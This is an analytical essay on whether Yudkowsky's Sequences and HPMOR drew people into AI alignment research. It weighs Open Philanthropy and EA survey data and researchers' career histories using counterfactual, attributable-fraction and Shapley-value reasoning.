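# Did rationalist writing change who became an alignment researcher?

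## What are the Sequences and HPMOR, and how do people enter alignment research?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and is part of the wider field of AI safety. Many alignment researchers trace their careers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about machines smarter than humans for more than twenty years. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote several hundred essays on reasoning and AI, known as the Sequences. From 2010 to 2015 he serialised an online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), in which Harry has a scientific education. "Rationalist writing" refers to both, along with related essays on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded.

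A researcher who says "HPMOR got me into this" is well placed to report that they read the book and later took up alignment research. But the claim also depends on what they would have done had they never read it, which nobody observed. They might be writing trading software, or they might have heard about alignment from a lecturer or a friend two years later and ended up in the same job.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of LessWrong's best-known essays, claims that he still meets MIT students in AI safety who mention their adviser when he asks them in public why they do it, but later admit to him in private that "it was the fanfic". (A wiki about his blog, Astral Codex Ten, lists the passage under *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.) This is his impression, not a count, and he is hardly a neutral observer. If he is right, some people whom the novel strongly influenced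 don't mention it publicly, so the public record could understate its influence on them even while it overstates its influence on others.

### What the writings contain

LessWrong's *All Articles*, an index of the essays, starts in 2006 with "The Martial Art of Rationality". Yudkowsky was then posting on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 his posts became the initial content of LessWrong. An edited selection came out in 2015 as the e-book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

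Most of the Sequences are about how to think, and long stretches don't mention AI. A typical lesson is that a belief should "pay rent" by telling you what to expect. In an example from the Alignment Forum's summaries of the book, *Rationality*, someone who knows the strength of gravity can predict where a watch's second hand will be when a bowling ball dropped from a roof hits the ground. But a student who learns from an English professor that some novelist is "post-utopian" may not have learned anything that changes what they expect.

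Yudkowsky addresses AI directly in some of the essays. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), he imagines a machine that repeatedly rewinds time until a chosen outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. This satisfies your request, which left out nearly everything you cared about. "Value Is Fragile" (2009) applies the same idea to the whole future. A powerful AI with almost all human values, but without boredom, might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated forever. A reader who accepts both essays already accepts much of the case for alignment research: a very capable system will pursue the goal it actually has, and people are bad at writing down the goal they mean.

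HPMOR is a work of fan fiction with 122 chapters and about 660,000 words, according to Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an entry in a fan-run encyclopedia. In Yudkowsky's version, Harry's aunt marries an Oxford professor and they raise Harry on science. At Hogwarts he runs experiments on magic, uses evidence to try to talk Draco Malfoy out of his prejudices, and sets out to improve the world on a scale that alarms the adults. There is almost no AI in the book. Some readers took Harry, who out-thinks everyone around him, as an allegory for a superintelligent machine, though Yudkowsky has reportedly denied that anything in the book is such an allegory. The clearest reference to AI is a joke for people who already know the subject. The inscription on the magic mirror, read backwards, includes "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for a 2004 proposal about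 what a superintelligent AI should be built to pursue.

So if HPMOR brings people into alignment, it can't be by making the argument. Alex Turner, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes the novel's effect on him in *Transcript*, the script of a talk to computer science students at his old college. He says it let him see through the eyes of someone who cares about the whole world and works out how to help it. He also says it made him want to fix his own thinking, which his cognitive psychology classes had not. He told the students that they could get the same benefits in other ways, and that HPMOR was just the best way he knew of.

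Accounts differ on whether Yudkowsky wrote HPMOR to recruit people. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* says flatly that he wrote it as a recruiting tool. Yudkowsky told Vice in 2015 that he had been reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction and the plot simply turned up in his head. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since he certainly used the story to promote his ideas about reasoning, however it began. His intention also matters less than it might seem, because whether a book recruits people doesn't depend only on whether its author meant it to.

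### From the novel to the field

Yudkowsky published HPMOR under the pen name "Less Wrong", as Fanlore notes, so readers curious about the author could find the LessWrong forum with one search. There they would find the Sequences and people arguing about them. LessWrong's old wiki attributes the site's rapid growth partly to discussion of the essays and partly to Yudkowsky's fiction.

The forum they reached, LessWrong, presented itself mainly as a place to learn to reason better. *About Less Wrong*, which describes the original site of 2009 to 2018, opens with experiments on human error and says the site is "devoted to refining the art of human rationality". But the site's founder and many of its regulars thought AI was the most important problem in the world, so a newcomer who came for the reasoning would run into alignment sooner or later.

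In the second year of his doctorate, Turner wrote under his forum name, TurnTrout, that he had stumbled on HPMOR a year earlier, then read the Sequences, then read about alignment and coherent extrapolated volition. By that point he thought alignment was a serious problem. *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, persuaded him that it was the main one.

In his talk, Turner says that in 2014 he rolled his eyes at a news item about Elon Musk's fear of extinction from AI and scrolled past it. He returned to the question in 2018, looked for the best arguments on each side, and decided that his first reaction had been wrong. HPMOR may have changed what he was willing to take seriously, since the news item had no effect on him. But he was also a doctoral student interested in AI, and Bostrom's book, which finally persuaded him, had been on sale for years. Turner's account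 doesn't settle whether he would have come to alignment later or never without HPMOR, and he probably couldn't settle it himself.

Turner thinks the order of reading mattered. In a comment on LessWrong, he agreed that HPMOR may be the best way to make someone want to read the Sequences, which look opaque at first. But he worried about how to convince people, especially those who don't read regularly, that it is more than a fun read for people with time to spare. He hadn't been a regular reader himself, and he attributed getting hooked to a slightly addictive personality. This suggests that people who finish the book are unusual to begin with, which makes its effect hard to measure.

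People entering alignment research could go on to several organisations. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its history it worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment, and it was one of very few places that paid people to do so. HPMOR helped to fund MIRI as well as to staff it. The *Timeline of the rationality community*, an online chronology, records that several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the institute through the novel. MIRI has since turned towards the general public. *Book Review*, Alexander's piece on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, describes the institute as betting that people are tired of careful messaging and will respond to a blunt case.

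The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops that try to turn the ideas in the Sequences into habits. Its founders filed the paperwork in July 2011, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, and Yudkowsky used HPMOR to ask readers for donations to it. In 2015, CFAR ran a summer fellowship for MIRI, aimed at people who might do alignment research. Someone who read HPMOR could therefore go on to a CFAR workshop and then meet potential colleagues at the fellowship.

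The LessWrong team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, in 2018. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both sites, says that in 2017, learning enough from public material to contribute to alignment was basically impossible or took more than 200 hours. The field depended on private conversations with a few researchers, mostly around MIRI and Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI. Lightcone estimates that by 2020, many people could get a workable start by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best LessWrong posts. That year, Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

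Lightcone published those figures in an appeal for donations, and they are based more on memory than on measurement. The trend they describe is still believable, and it suggests the writings could have helped people in different ways at different times. If learning alignment in 2012 meant getting to know the right dozen people, a novel that drew readers into that social circle gave them something a good textbook would not have. By 2020, someone with no contacts in the field could learn a fair amount alone in a week.

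Effective altruism (EA), the related movement that comes up most often in these stories, uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It directs many of its members towards AI safety. Its membership overlaps heavily with LessWrong's, and people have moved in both directions. Some found EA through HPMOR, while others began by giving to malaria charities and read the novel last.

### The other ways in

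Anyone who asks what a reader would have done without Yudkowsky has to ask when, because the alternatives opened one at a time:

- 2011: career advice from effective altruists. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that began in Oxford, helps people choose work that does the most good. It came to rank the risks of advanced AI at or near the top of its list of problems.
- July 2014: *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's book set out the case for worrying about machines smarter than humans in the form of academic philosophy, from a university press.
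- June 2016: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors described five practical research problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because its reward says nothing about vases. A machine-learning student could start on these without any view about superintelligence.
- 2016 and 2017: safety teams at the laboratories. By June 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were publishing together, on training a system from human judgements of its behaviour. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021.
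- 2018 onwards: training programmes open to outsiders. AI Safety Camp held its first camp in 2018, and MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, started in late 2021.
- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT. OpenAI's chatbot put AI in front of the general public, and in the spring of 2023 open letters about its dangers, with well-known scientists among the signatories, made front-page news.

Somebody who found the Sequences in 2009 had none of these. Somebody who picked up HPMOR in 2017, as Turner seems to have done, had the first four, and a student who reads it now has all six plus a good chance of having heard about the risks at school. The same sentence, "HPMOR got me into this", is therefore a much bolder claim from the first person than from the last. (Whether the later routes would themselves have opened without Yudkowsky's writings is another matter, and a harder one.)

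People also don't keep to one route. Admirers of HPMOR often name Neel Nanda among the researchers it brought in, but he also came through the newer system and helped build it. Robert Wiblin, interviewing him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduces him as the leader, at 26, of a safety team at Google DeepMind who has mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom now work at major AI companies. If one of those seven credits Nanda, some of the credit might indirectly belong to the novel. But Nanda might have reached the same position without it, through a mathematics degree and a friend in EA, in which case the novel deserves much less credit.

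Three questions remain about the people who credit the writings. Would they have entered the field anyway, by another route? How much of the credit is inflated, given that people who finish HPMOR's 660,000 words probably differed from the general public before they started? And were the researchers who came this way better than those the field would otherwise have had, or only easier to notice? No controlled study of these questions seems to exist, so the evidence has to come from surveys, personal histories like Turner's, and the few attempts to hand out the books and see what happened.

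## How many researchers credit these writings?

In the most recent large count, 37 of 329 respondents (11%) put Yudkowsky's writing among the four things that had most influenced their careers. That's more than twice as many as named any other author's writing, but university groups got 82 mentions. The figures come from a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety and EA work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Asya Bergal, who works there, reports them in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

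The 329 people worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks in general, and not all of them were alignment researchers. People can also mean quite different things when they say a book influenced them. Open Philanthropy published much more detail about a similar survey in 2020, so that is the better place to see what such a number includes.

### The 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy sent 242 invitations and got back 217 completed forms, a high response rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. It paid each person $200. Staff and advisers had picked people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, favouring those who had come to their attention since mid-2017. Most were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which is intended to protect the long-run future and includes preventing engineered pandemics as well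 as alignment research.

Eli Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted the respondents by the work they seemed headed for. His categories included technical AI work, AI policy, academic research on global priorities, and building the EA movement. He classed many respondents as "unsure" because they were so young. Of the respondents, 68% had studied a science, technology, engineering or maths subject, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. The published credit figures combine all these groups.

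The first question about credit was open-ended, so respondents could name anything from their mothers to 80,000 Hours. They thought back over their lives since they became teenagers and listed whatever had raised the amount of good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Then they chose the four most important items. Open Philanthropy calculated two measures from these answers: the share of all 867 choices that went to a given book or organisation, and the share of respondents who mentioned it anywhere in this part of the form.

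Next came a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms from EA and the communities around it. For each one, respondents ticked how much it had helped or hindered them, and Open Philanthropy converted the ticks into points: +1 for "slightly helped", +3 for "helped" and +10 for "helped a lot", with −1, −3 and −10 for the matching kinds of hindrance. Nobody was supposed to use either extreme more than three times. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for the same book, the book got the average, (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. An item's score was its share of all the net points:

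$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\sum_r p_{r,i}}{\sum_j\sum_r p_{r,j}}$$

Here $p_{r,i}$ is the number of points that respondent $r$ gave to item $i$. (Another version multiplied each person's points by a guess at the value of their career.) On this scale, a book that slightly helped ten people ties with a book that helped one person a lot. That weighting is a judgement call, and a different one could have changed the ranking.

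For the remaining measure, respondents simply named the three items on the list that had helped them most, and Open Philanthropy counted the names.

Nobody asked the respondents directly what got them into alignment. Someone who had already decided to work on AI could read the Sequences, feel that they reasoned better afterwards, and honestly tick "helped a lot", so we can't infer from that answer whether the Sequences recruited people.

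### What the respondents credited

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* puts Yudkowsky's works in a top group of influences that did well on several of the measures. The others in the group are 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the EA Global conferences), local and university EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's research centre at Oxford), and the works of Bostrom and of the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong, counted separately, is in a "second tier" with OpenAI and CFAR because it did as well as the top group on some measures but worse on others. Rose doesn't rank the items within either tier.

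The form listed Yudkowsky and LessWrong as separate items, and respondents were supposed to keep the effect of the forum apart from the effect of the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing. Someone who read the Sequences on LessWrong and argued about them in the comments had to divide a single experience between the two items. Rationalist writing as a whole may therefore deserve more credit than either item suggests. HPMOR seems to have been counted under the same item as the Sequences, and the published results don't separate the two.

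A place in the top tier may also suggest more influence than an item had, since no item got more than 10% of the points. Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be over 100 times as influential as the rest, but the differences in the data looked much smaller. Among the 34 items, written works of every kind got 20–30% of the credit, compared with 60–70% for organisations and 10–20% for groups and platforms. When Rose included conversations with particular people, which he could do only for the open question, the share for written works fell to about 15%, and conversations got about 30%.

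The 15% counts only choices that fitted one of those categories, which were about 38% of the 867. The rest went to things like an open-minded temperament, a supportive family or "the EA community". So when 217 people each named the four things that had mattered most, books, essays and blogs by all authors received about 6% of the choices, or roughly 50. Yudkowsky's works did well on this measure, but that didn't take many people, since CFAR came roughly fourth with fewer than 16.

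Rose thinks most of the effects in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018. The median respondent first met EA or related ideas in 2015, when there were already other routes in. The survey mostly missed people who found the Sequences in 2008 and were well known in the field long before 2017. Those early readers would probably credit the Sequences more, since there was little else to read. If so, the 2020 results understate how much credit the essays have earned over their whole history.

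### Where people first heard of these ideas

Open Philanthropy also sorted the same 217 people by how they had first come across EA or related ideas, including rationality and Bostrom's work on extinction, because people's first contact with a community may differ from what they later credit. Another person played some part in 36% of these first contacts.

Open Philanthropy made some odd sorting decisions. Suppose a friend casually mentions HPMOR, and you read it, love it and end up spending your evenings on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy counted that as coming in through HPMOR, reasoning that any friend could have recommended the book but no other book could have taken its place. This is generous to the book, because if nobody else you knew would ever have suggested it, the friend looks at least as important. Open Philanthropy admitted that the distinction might be a bad one.

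LessWrong and HPMOR had each introduced a somewhat larger share of these respondents than of the wider EA community. The comparison comes from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs and anyone in the movement can take. In *EA Survey 2020*, respondents most often first heard of EA through a personal contact (16.3%), followed by 80,000 Hours (12.8%).

LessWrong was once much more prominent in these surveys. In an early one, it was among the top three places where people had first heard of EA, along with friends and Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Its share was 12% in 2018 and 9.6% in 2019. Sleegers and Moss found in *EA Survey 2022* that LessWrong had become less common as a first contact over the years, and that fewer people now thought it important in getting them involved. The share for personal contacts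 had risen to 22.6%.

The decline shows that a newcomer to EA in 2022 was less likely to have found it through LessWrong than a newcomer in 2014. It doesn't prove that LessWrong stopped recruiting, because 80,000 Hours and the university groups grew a lot over the same period, and LessWrong's share could have fallen even if it brought in just as many people.

Sleegers and Moss found that, among people who had first heard of EA through a book, HPMOR was the most commonly mentioned after Singer's books and *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to EA by the philosopher William MacAskill. This is surprising because those books argue for giving effectively, while HPMOR is a novel about a boy wizard. Its true share is uncertain because in 2020 people who came through the novel tended to tick "LessWrong", while some of the 2022 respondents ticked the box for books. Scott Alexander's blog, which had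 its own box, had introduced more than a third as many people as all the books, articles and other blogs combined.

The EA Survey covers a lot of people who care mainly about malaria or factory farming. Their answers aren't much of a guide to alignment researchers, and one of the surveys gives an idea of how far off they might be. 12% of its whole sample had first heard of EA through LessWrong, but among those who supported work on AI and the long-term future the share was 26%. So alignment researchers probably credit rationalist writing more often than any of these mixed groups do. That goes for Open Philanthropy's respondents too, though less strongly, since many of them already worked on AI. (It doesn't follow that LessWrong made them care about AI. People who were already worried about it had more reason to visit.)

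### The 2023 survey

By 2023 Open Philanthropy was asking a slightly different question. Respondents listed, without prompting, the four influences that had been most important to their current career path. Bergal reports how many people named each one, and these are the most common answers along with the best-known authors:

| Influence | People who named it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
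| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

The three rows can't simply be added, because one person could name more than one of Yudkowsky, LessWrong and Alexander. If everyone who named LessWrong or Alexander also named Yudkowsky, 37 people (11%) credited rationalist writing in this broad sense. If nobody named more than one of the three, the total is 58 (18%).

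These figures can't be compared with the 2020 ones to show a trend, because the earlier percentages are mostly shares of credit and these are shares of people. Yudkowsky's large lead over the other authors is still striking, since Bergal says that the survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, more than ten years after he wrote most of the Sequences. She also warns that Open Philanthropy recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations it funds, and that respondents may have had those organisations in mind because they knew who was asking.

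Nearly all of this happened before ChatGPT. Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through EA, and that it is now more common to encounter it directly. Her examples of recent popular material include *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A researcher who enters the field now might well credit Yudkowsky because of the second, a book that no one in these surveys could have cited.

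### Some readers' histories

A few of the people surveyed have given longer accounts of what influenced them. Neel Nanda's, which Bergal quotes, starts with reading HPMOR at 14. It led him to LessWrong and to EA, and he got "generally curious". At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a summer camp on rationality for mathematically gifted teenagers, and met people from the community. At Cambridge he made friends through the EA group. He still expected to go into finance, and he thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague".

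In his second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him on a call that he didn't need to be certain before trying anything, and put him in touch with people who worked on safety at the laboratories. He already knew some of them but hadn't got round to asking. When he graduated in 2020, the pandemic had made a master's degree unappealing, and he nearly accepted a job at Jane Street, a trading firm. Instead he did three safety internships in a row. Then Anthropic hired him, and he found he was very good at working out what goes on inside neural networks. He says it was "pretty overdetermined" after that that he would stay.

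HPMOR comes first in Nanda's story, and everything after it might depend on it. But the decision came about six years after the novel, and at the end of that time he was still leaning towards finance. It would be just as natural to give the phone call the main credit.

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, also read HPMOR and LessWrong at school. He didn't expect advanced AI soon, and did a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland. His worries moved from climate change to nuclear winter, and he came back to AI around 2020 through EA and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival. When Bergal asked him what had mattered most, he ranked seven things, with his university's EA group first, *The Precipice* second, a 2022 workshop in Berkeley third, and HPMOR fourth. He credits HPMOR with the idea of "heroic responsibility" (roughly, that you answer for how things turn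 out even after you have handed the problem to someone in charge) and with leading him to the Sequences.

Kidd ranks Yudkowsky fourth among his influences, so he counts as crediting Yudkowsky if asked for his top four but not his top three. Open Philanthropy used both cut-offs in 2020.

Alex Turner was older and already a doctoral student when he began to take alignment seriously. Writing as TurnTrout, he recalled wondering whether it was "too late" to start on the mathematics and whether he was too far behind people like Yudkowsky to make a difference. He decided that somebody had to do the work, then changed his research topic and his supervisor. But he said that his path had taken a lot of time and might be unrealistic to recommend, and he wanted to talk about how to win people over through friends.

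Ramana Kumar began reading LessWrong around the time it launched, and the Sequences introduced him to extinction risk and alignment. He was then doing a computer science doctorate on using software to check mathematical proofs. He applied to a MIRI workshop, collaborated with people he met there, and later joined DeepMind's safety team. The Sequences played a more direct role in Kumar's history than in any of the others. He had few other ways to hear about alignment that early, but he was also working on proofs about software, a subject close to MIRI's interests.

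William Saunders, who went on to OpenAI's alignment team, read a lot of early rationalist and EA material while studying computer science. He then did a master's degree and spent a year and a half at Google before working on safety. Justin Shovelain's case is unusual because he was reading Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list in about 2003, before the Sequences existed, and chose his university courses to suit the problem. Turner, Kumar and Saunders were already in computing when they first read this material, while Nanda and Kidd were still at school and could have gone into almost any field.

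Many people describe how they entered the field without mentioning Yudkowsky. Bergal collected nine histories from people who had entered in the previous five years or so, and only Nanda and Kidd mention HPMOR. She chose the nine herself to illustrate what she hears, so two in nine isn't a rate for the field. Among the other seven, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, was handed *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. Max Nadeau seems to have needed an introduction to the field more than an argument for it. He had decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he had no idea that anyone was working on this until he met the safety community at Harvard.

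A count of credits adds one for each story like these that includes the text. Nanda would add one for HPMOR, and so would someone who read it last year, after a decade in the field, and found it inspiring. The 11% is the share of people in or near the field who included Yudkowsky's writing in their account of how they got there. It would be the same if those 37 people were his only readers, or if a million others had read him and done something else. Rose says his survey is mostly about success stories. If another 14-year-old had loved HPMOR as much as Nanda did, gone to the same camp and then taken the job at Jane Street, Open Philanthropy would have had no reason to survey him.

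## What would it mean for a reader to have entered anyway?

People who say that an HPMOR fan "would have come anyway" can mean different things. They may mean that she would have entered alignment research eventually, that she would have entered at about the same time, or that she would have worked on the same kind of problem. They may also mean that somebody else would have done her work if she hadn't.

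Ramana Kumar read the Sequences during his doctorate on machine-checked proofs and then went to a MIRI workshop. If he had missed the essays but become an alignment researcher after hearing about the field from a colleague in 2017, then by a simple count of researchers the essays made no difference. But he would have started years later, and he might have gone straight to a laboratory and never worked on MIRI's kind of mathematics. We can't learn from his history whether anyone else would have done his early work, because that depends on who else wanted to do it.

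The *counterfactual effect* of a text is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis thought about causes in general this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). He added that when you imagine the cause away, you normally leave everything before it as it was. So if we imagine that a 14-year-old never read HPMOR, he keeps his curiosity, his school and his friends. It would be a mistake to assume that he must also have been less bookish and would therefore have gone into finance, because that attributes the effect of his character to the novel. Comparing readers with non-readers can lead to the same mistake if the readers were already more bookish.

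### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, defines two measures that people often confuse. The *probability of necessity* applies to people who read the text and entered the field. It is the chance that such a person would not have entered without reading it:

$$PN=P(Y_{x'}=\text{false}\mid X=\text{true},\,Y=\text{true})$$

Here $X$ stands for reading the text, $Y$ for entering the field, and $Y_{x'}$ for whether the person would have entered had they not read it. The *probability of sufficiency* applies to people who did neither. It is the chance that such a person would have entered if they had read the text:

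$$PS=P(Y_x=\text{true}\mid X=\text{false},\,Y=\text{false})$$

Suppose 100,000 people read a novel and 50 of them become alignment researchers, 30 of whom would otherwise have done something else. The probability of necessity is 30/50, or 60%. If giving the novel to another 100,000 people outside the field would bring in 30 of them, the probability of sufficiency is 0.03%. A sceptic who says that hardly anyone who finishes HPMOR goes into alignment is right about sufficiency, but a researcher who says "I wouldn't be here without it" is making a claim about necessity. Pearl compares this to a gunman firing from 1,000 metres, who can't defend himself after hitting someone by pointing out that such shots nearly always miss.

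Pearl also proves that each measure can change without the other. Adding a new, independent way of producing the outcome leaves the old cause as sufficient as before. So career advice from 80,000 Hours could make HPMOR less necessary without making the novel any less persuasive. A random obstacle leaves necessity unchanged. If half of the people who wanted to enter failed to find a job for unrelated reasons, fewer readers would become researchers, but the same share of those who did would have needed the book.

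Necessity is therefore the measure to use for who would have entered anyway. Estimating it requires comparing readers with similar non-readers and making some strong assumptions. It also requires a deadline, because Pearl's definition covers only whether something happens within a set period, not when it happens.

### Converted, or only early?

*Conversion* brings in someone who would never have entered, and *acceleration* brings in someone who would have entered later. Imagine a reader who finds the Sequences at the start of 2010 and takes up alignment research straight away. Had she not read them, she would have had a 5% chance of finding the field by another route in each year from 2010 to 2015. The yearly chance would have been 15% from 2016 to 2022, and 30% from 2023 to 2025. These rates are invented, but they rise because the other routes opened over time. Her chances of having arrived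 anyway by the end of 2015, 2022 and 2025 are:

$$\begin{aligned}
1-0.95^6&\approx 26\%\\
1-0.95^6\times 0.85^7&\approx 76\%\\
1-0.95^6\times 0.85^7\times 0.70^3&\approx 92\%
\end{aligned}$$

Someone estimating the probability of necessity at the end of 2015 would put it at 74%, but ten years later they would put it at 8%, even though the essays and their effect on her had not changed.

Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) distinguish "excess" cases of a disease from "etiologic" cases. Excess cases would not have occurred by the cut-off date without the exposure, while etiologic cases are those in which the exposure played a part, even if it only brought the disease on sooner. Their most extreme example is rabies among Americans born in 1860. Everyone it killed would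 have died within 120 years anyway, so rabies caused no excess deaths over that period.

A fixed cut-off date also distorts comparisons between readers. This table applies the same invented rates to people who read the essays, and entered, at the start of three different years:

| Year of reading | Chance the text was necessary, judged after three years | Chance it was necessary, judged at the end of 2025 | Average years gained by the end of 2025 |
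|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 86% | 8% | about 9 |
| 2017 | 61% | 13% | about 5 |
| 2023 | 34% | 34% | about 2 |

If we judge the essays' effect at the end of 2025, they seem to have mattered most to the most recent reader, only because she has had the least time to find another way into the field. Counting the years each reader gained by entering earlier gives a more sensible picture. Greenland and Robins recommend this kind of measure, such as years of life lost, when timing matters.

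The 92% assumes that all such readers had the same yearly chances of entering the field without the essays, which can't be right. Suppose half had double those chances and the other half had none. The average in the first year would still be 5%, but only about 50% would have entered by 2025, and the essays would have converted the rest. Some readers probably had no other route into the field, perhaps including novelists or traders who never went near a computer science department or an EA group.

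Even with a perfect experiment, we might not be able to identify the readers who would have become researchers anyway, but later. Greenland and Robins imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the exposure. The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18, or it may have brought all 24 forward by five years, including six that would otherwise have occurred after the 20 years. Likewise, if 24 readers and 18 otherwise identical non-readers became researchers, we still couldn't say whether the essays had changed six careers or 24. The average number of years gained is easier to estimate, because it requires only a good comparison group, not knowledge of how each person was affected.

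Researchers can at least say which of the two they think happened. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, alumni of the MATS training programme described how it affected what they did next. One who founded PRISM Eval said that MATS had sped this up by more than six months. Another, who founded Cadenza Labs, wrote: "Probably no version of this would have happened otherwise." The answer about Timaeus, a third organisation, began "Very hard to say", followed by a guess of more than a year of acceleration. These answers are more useful than simply crediting the programme, though MATS warns in a later analysis that such answers are subjective and that its survey leans towards engaged and successful alumni. The alumni were also judging a recent programme, whereas someone who read HPMOR at 14 has to imagine a whole adolescence without it.

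If the imaginary reader of 2010 arrived nine years early, she would have made up a larger share of the field. One more person adds 5% to a field of 20 but only 0.1% to a field of 1,000. An early researcher can also help choose the problems, write the introductions that later students read, and bring in colleagues who then bring in others. But hardly anyone would have paid her in 2010, and there were no large language models to experiment on. She could have spent years on mathematics that nobody later used, when the same years in a machine-learning department would have made her a better researcher in 2019. Early arrival seems most valuable when it draws in other people, since someone else would often have had the same technical idea a few years later. A count of researchers in 2025 could therefore miss most of what the essays did, because it would include her as one person whether she entered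 in 2010 or 2019.

### When another route was waiting

If a university EA group would have persuaded the same reader a year later, then without the Sequences the field would have lost only one year of her work. She still entered through the Sequences, though, and never met the group.

Philosophers call this pre-emption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's standard case, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds his fire when he sees the other pull her trigger. Her shot kills the dictator, though he would have died without it. Lewis dealt with such cases by following the chain of events. The bullet in mid-air depends on her having taken aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then her partner has stood down. For the reader, the chain might run from the essays to a LessWrong account, then to a friend she made in the comments, and then to a job. It can therefore be true both that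 the Sequences brought her in and that she would have come anyway. Courts tend to favour the first claim. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that they accept something as a cause if, without it, the outcome would have come later or not at all. The second claim matters more to someone deciding whether to print another thousand copies.

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that a true cause of a disease may appear to have no effect when enough people have a second route to the disease. They also show that these backups are more common when both routes depend on the same trait. For example, suppose HPMOR works only on readers with a taste for mathematics, and the EA route needs two other traits. If 40% of readers have each of the three traits, independently of the others, then the EA route is also open to 16% (0.4 × 0.4)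 of the people on whom the novel works. If the EA route instead needs the taste for mathematics and only one other trait, that share rises to 40%.

The second version seems closer to the truth. Teenagers who love a story about a boy testing hypotheses at Hogwarts are the sort of people who would later be interested in an EA group. That lowers the chance that any one of them needed the book to enter the field, however much they loved it.

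### Splitting the credit

Credit is hard to assign when a career has more than one cause. If a reader discovers HPMOR and an EA group in the same month, and either would have been enough to make her an alignment researcher, then removing just one wouldn't change her career. Each therefore has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though she would be working elsewhere if she had found neither. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. The world would still have had calculus if one of them had been missing, so neither gets any credit by this measure.

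The opposite problem arises when both influences are necessary. Perhaps the novel made her care about the problem and a call with a careers adviser got her to act, and if either had been missing, she would have become a trader. A funder could then credit 100% of her career to the novel and 100% to the call, and by adding these up would count two researchers instead of one. Greenland and Robins describe the same problem in lung cancer among smokers exposed to asbestos, where the shares due to smoking and to asbestos add up to more than 100%.

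Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that always adds up to the total. You imagine the influences arriving in every possible order, note what each adds when it arrives, and take the average. With a book $B$ and an EA group $E$, the book's share is

$$\phi_B=\tfrac12\,[v(B)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(B,E)-v(E)]$$

where $v$ is 1 if that set of influences would have been enough to bring her in and 0 if not. When either is enough alone, this comes to ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. When both are necessary, it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. The group gets the other half in each case.

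Sempere's example is a good argument for such a rule. Twenty people can either join a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or work alone on projects worth 10 units each. If each wants the largest counterfactual effect, all twenty join the project, since each can then claim the full 100, but together they produce 100 units instead of the 200 they would have produced alone. If they use Shapley values, each person's share of the project is only 5, so they work alone.

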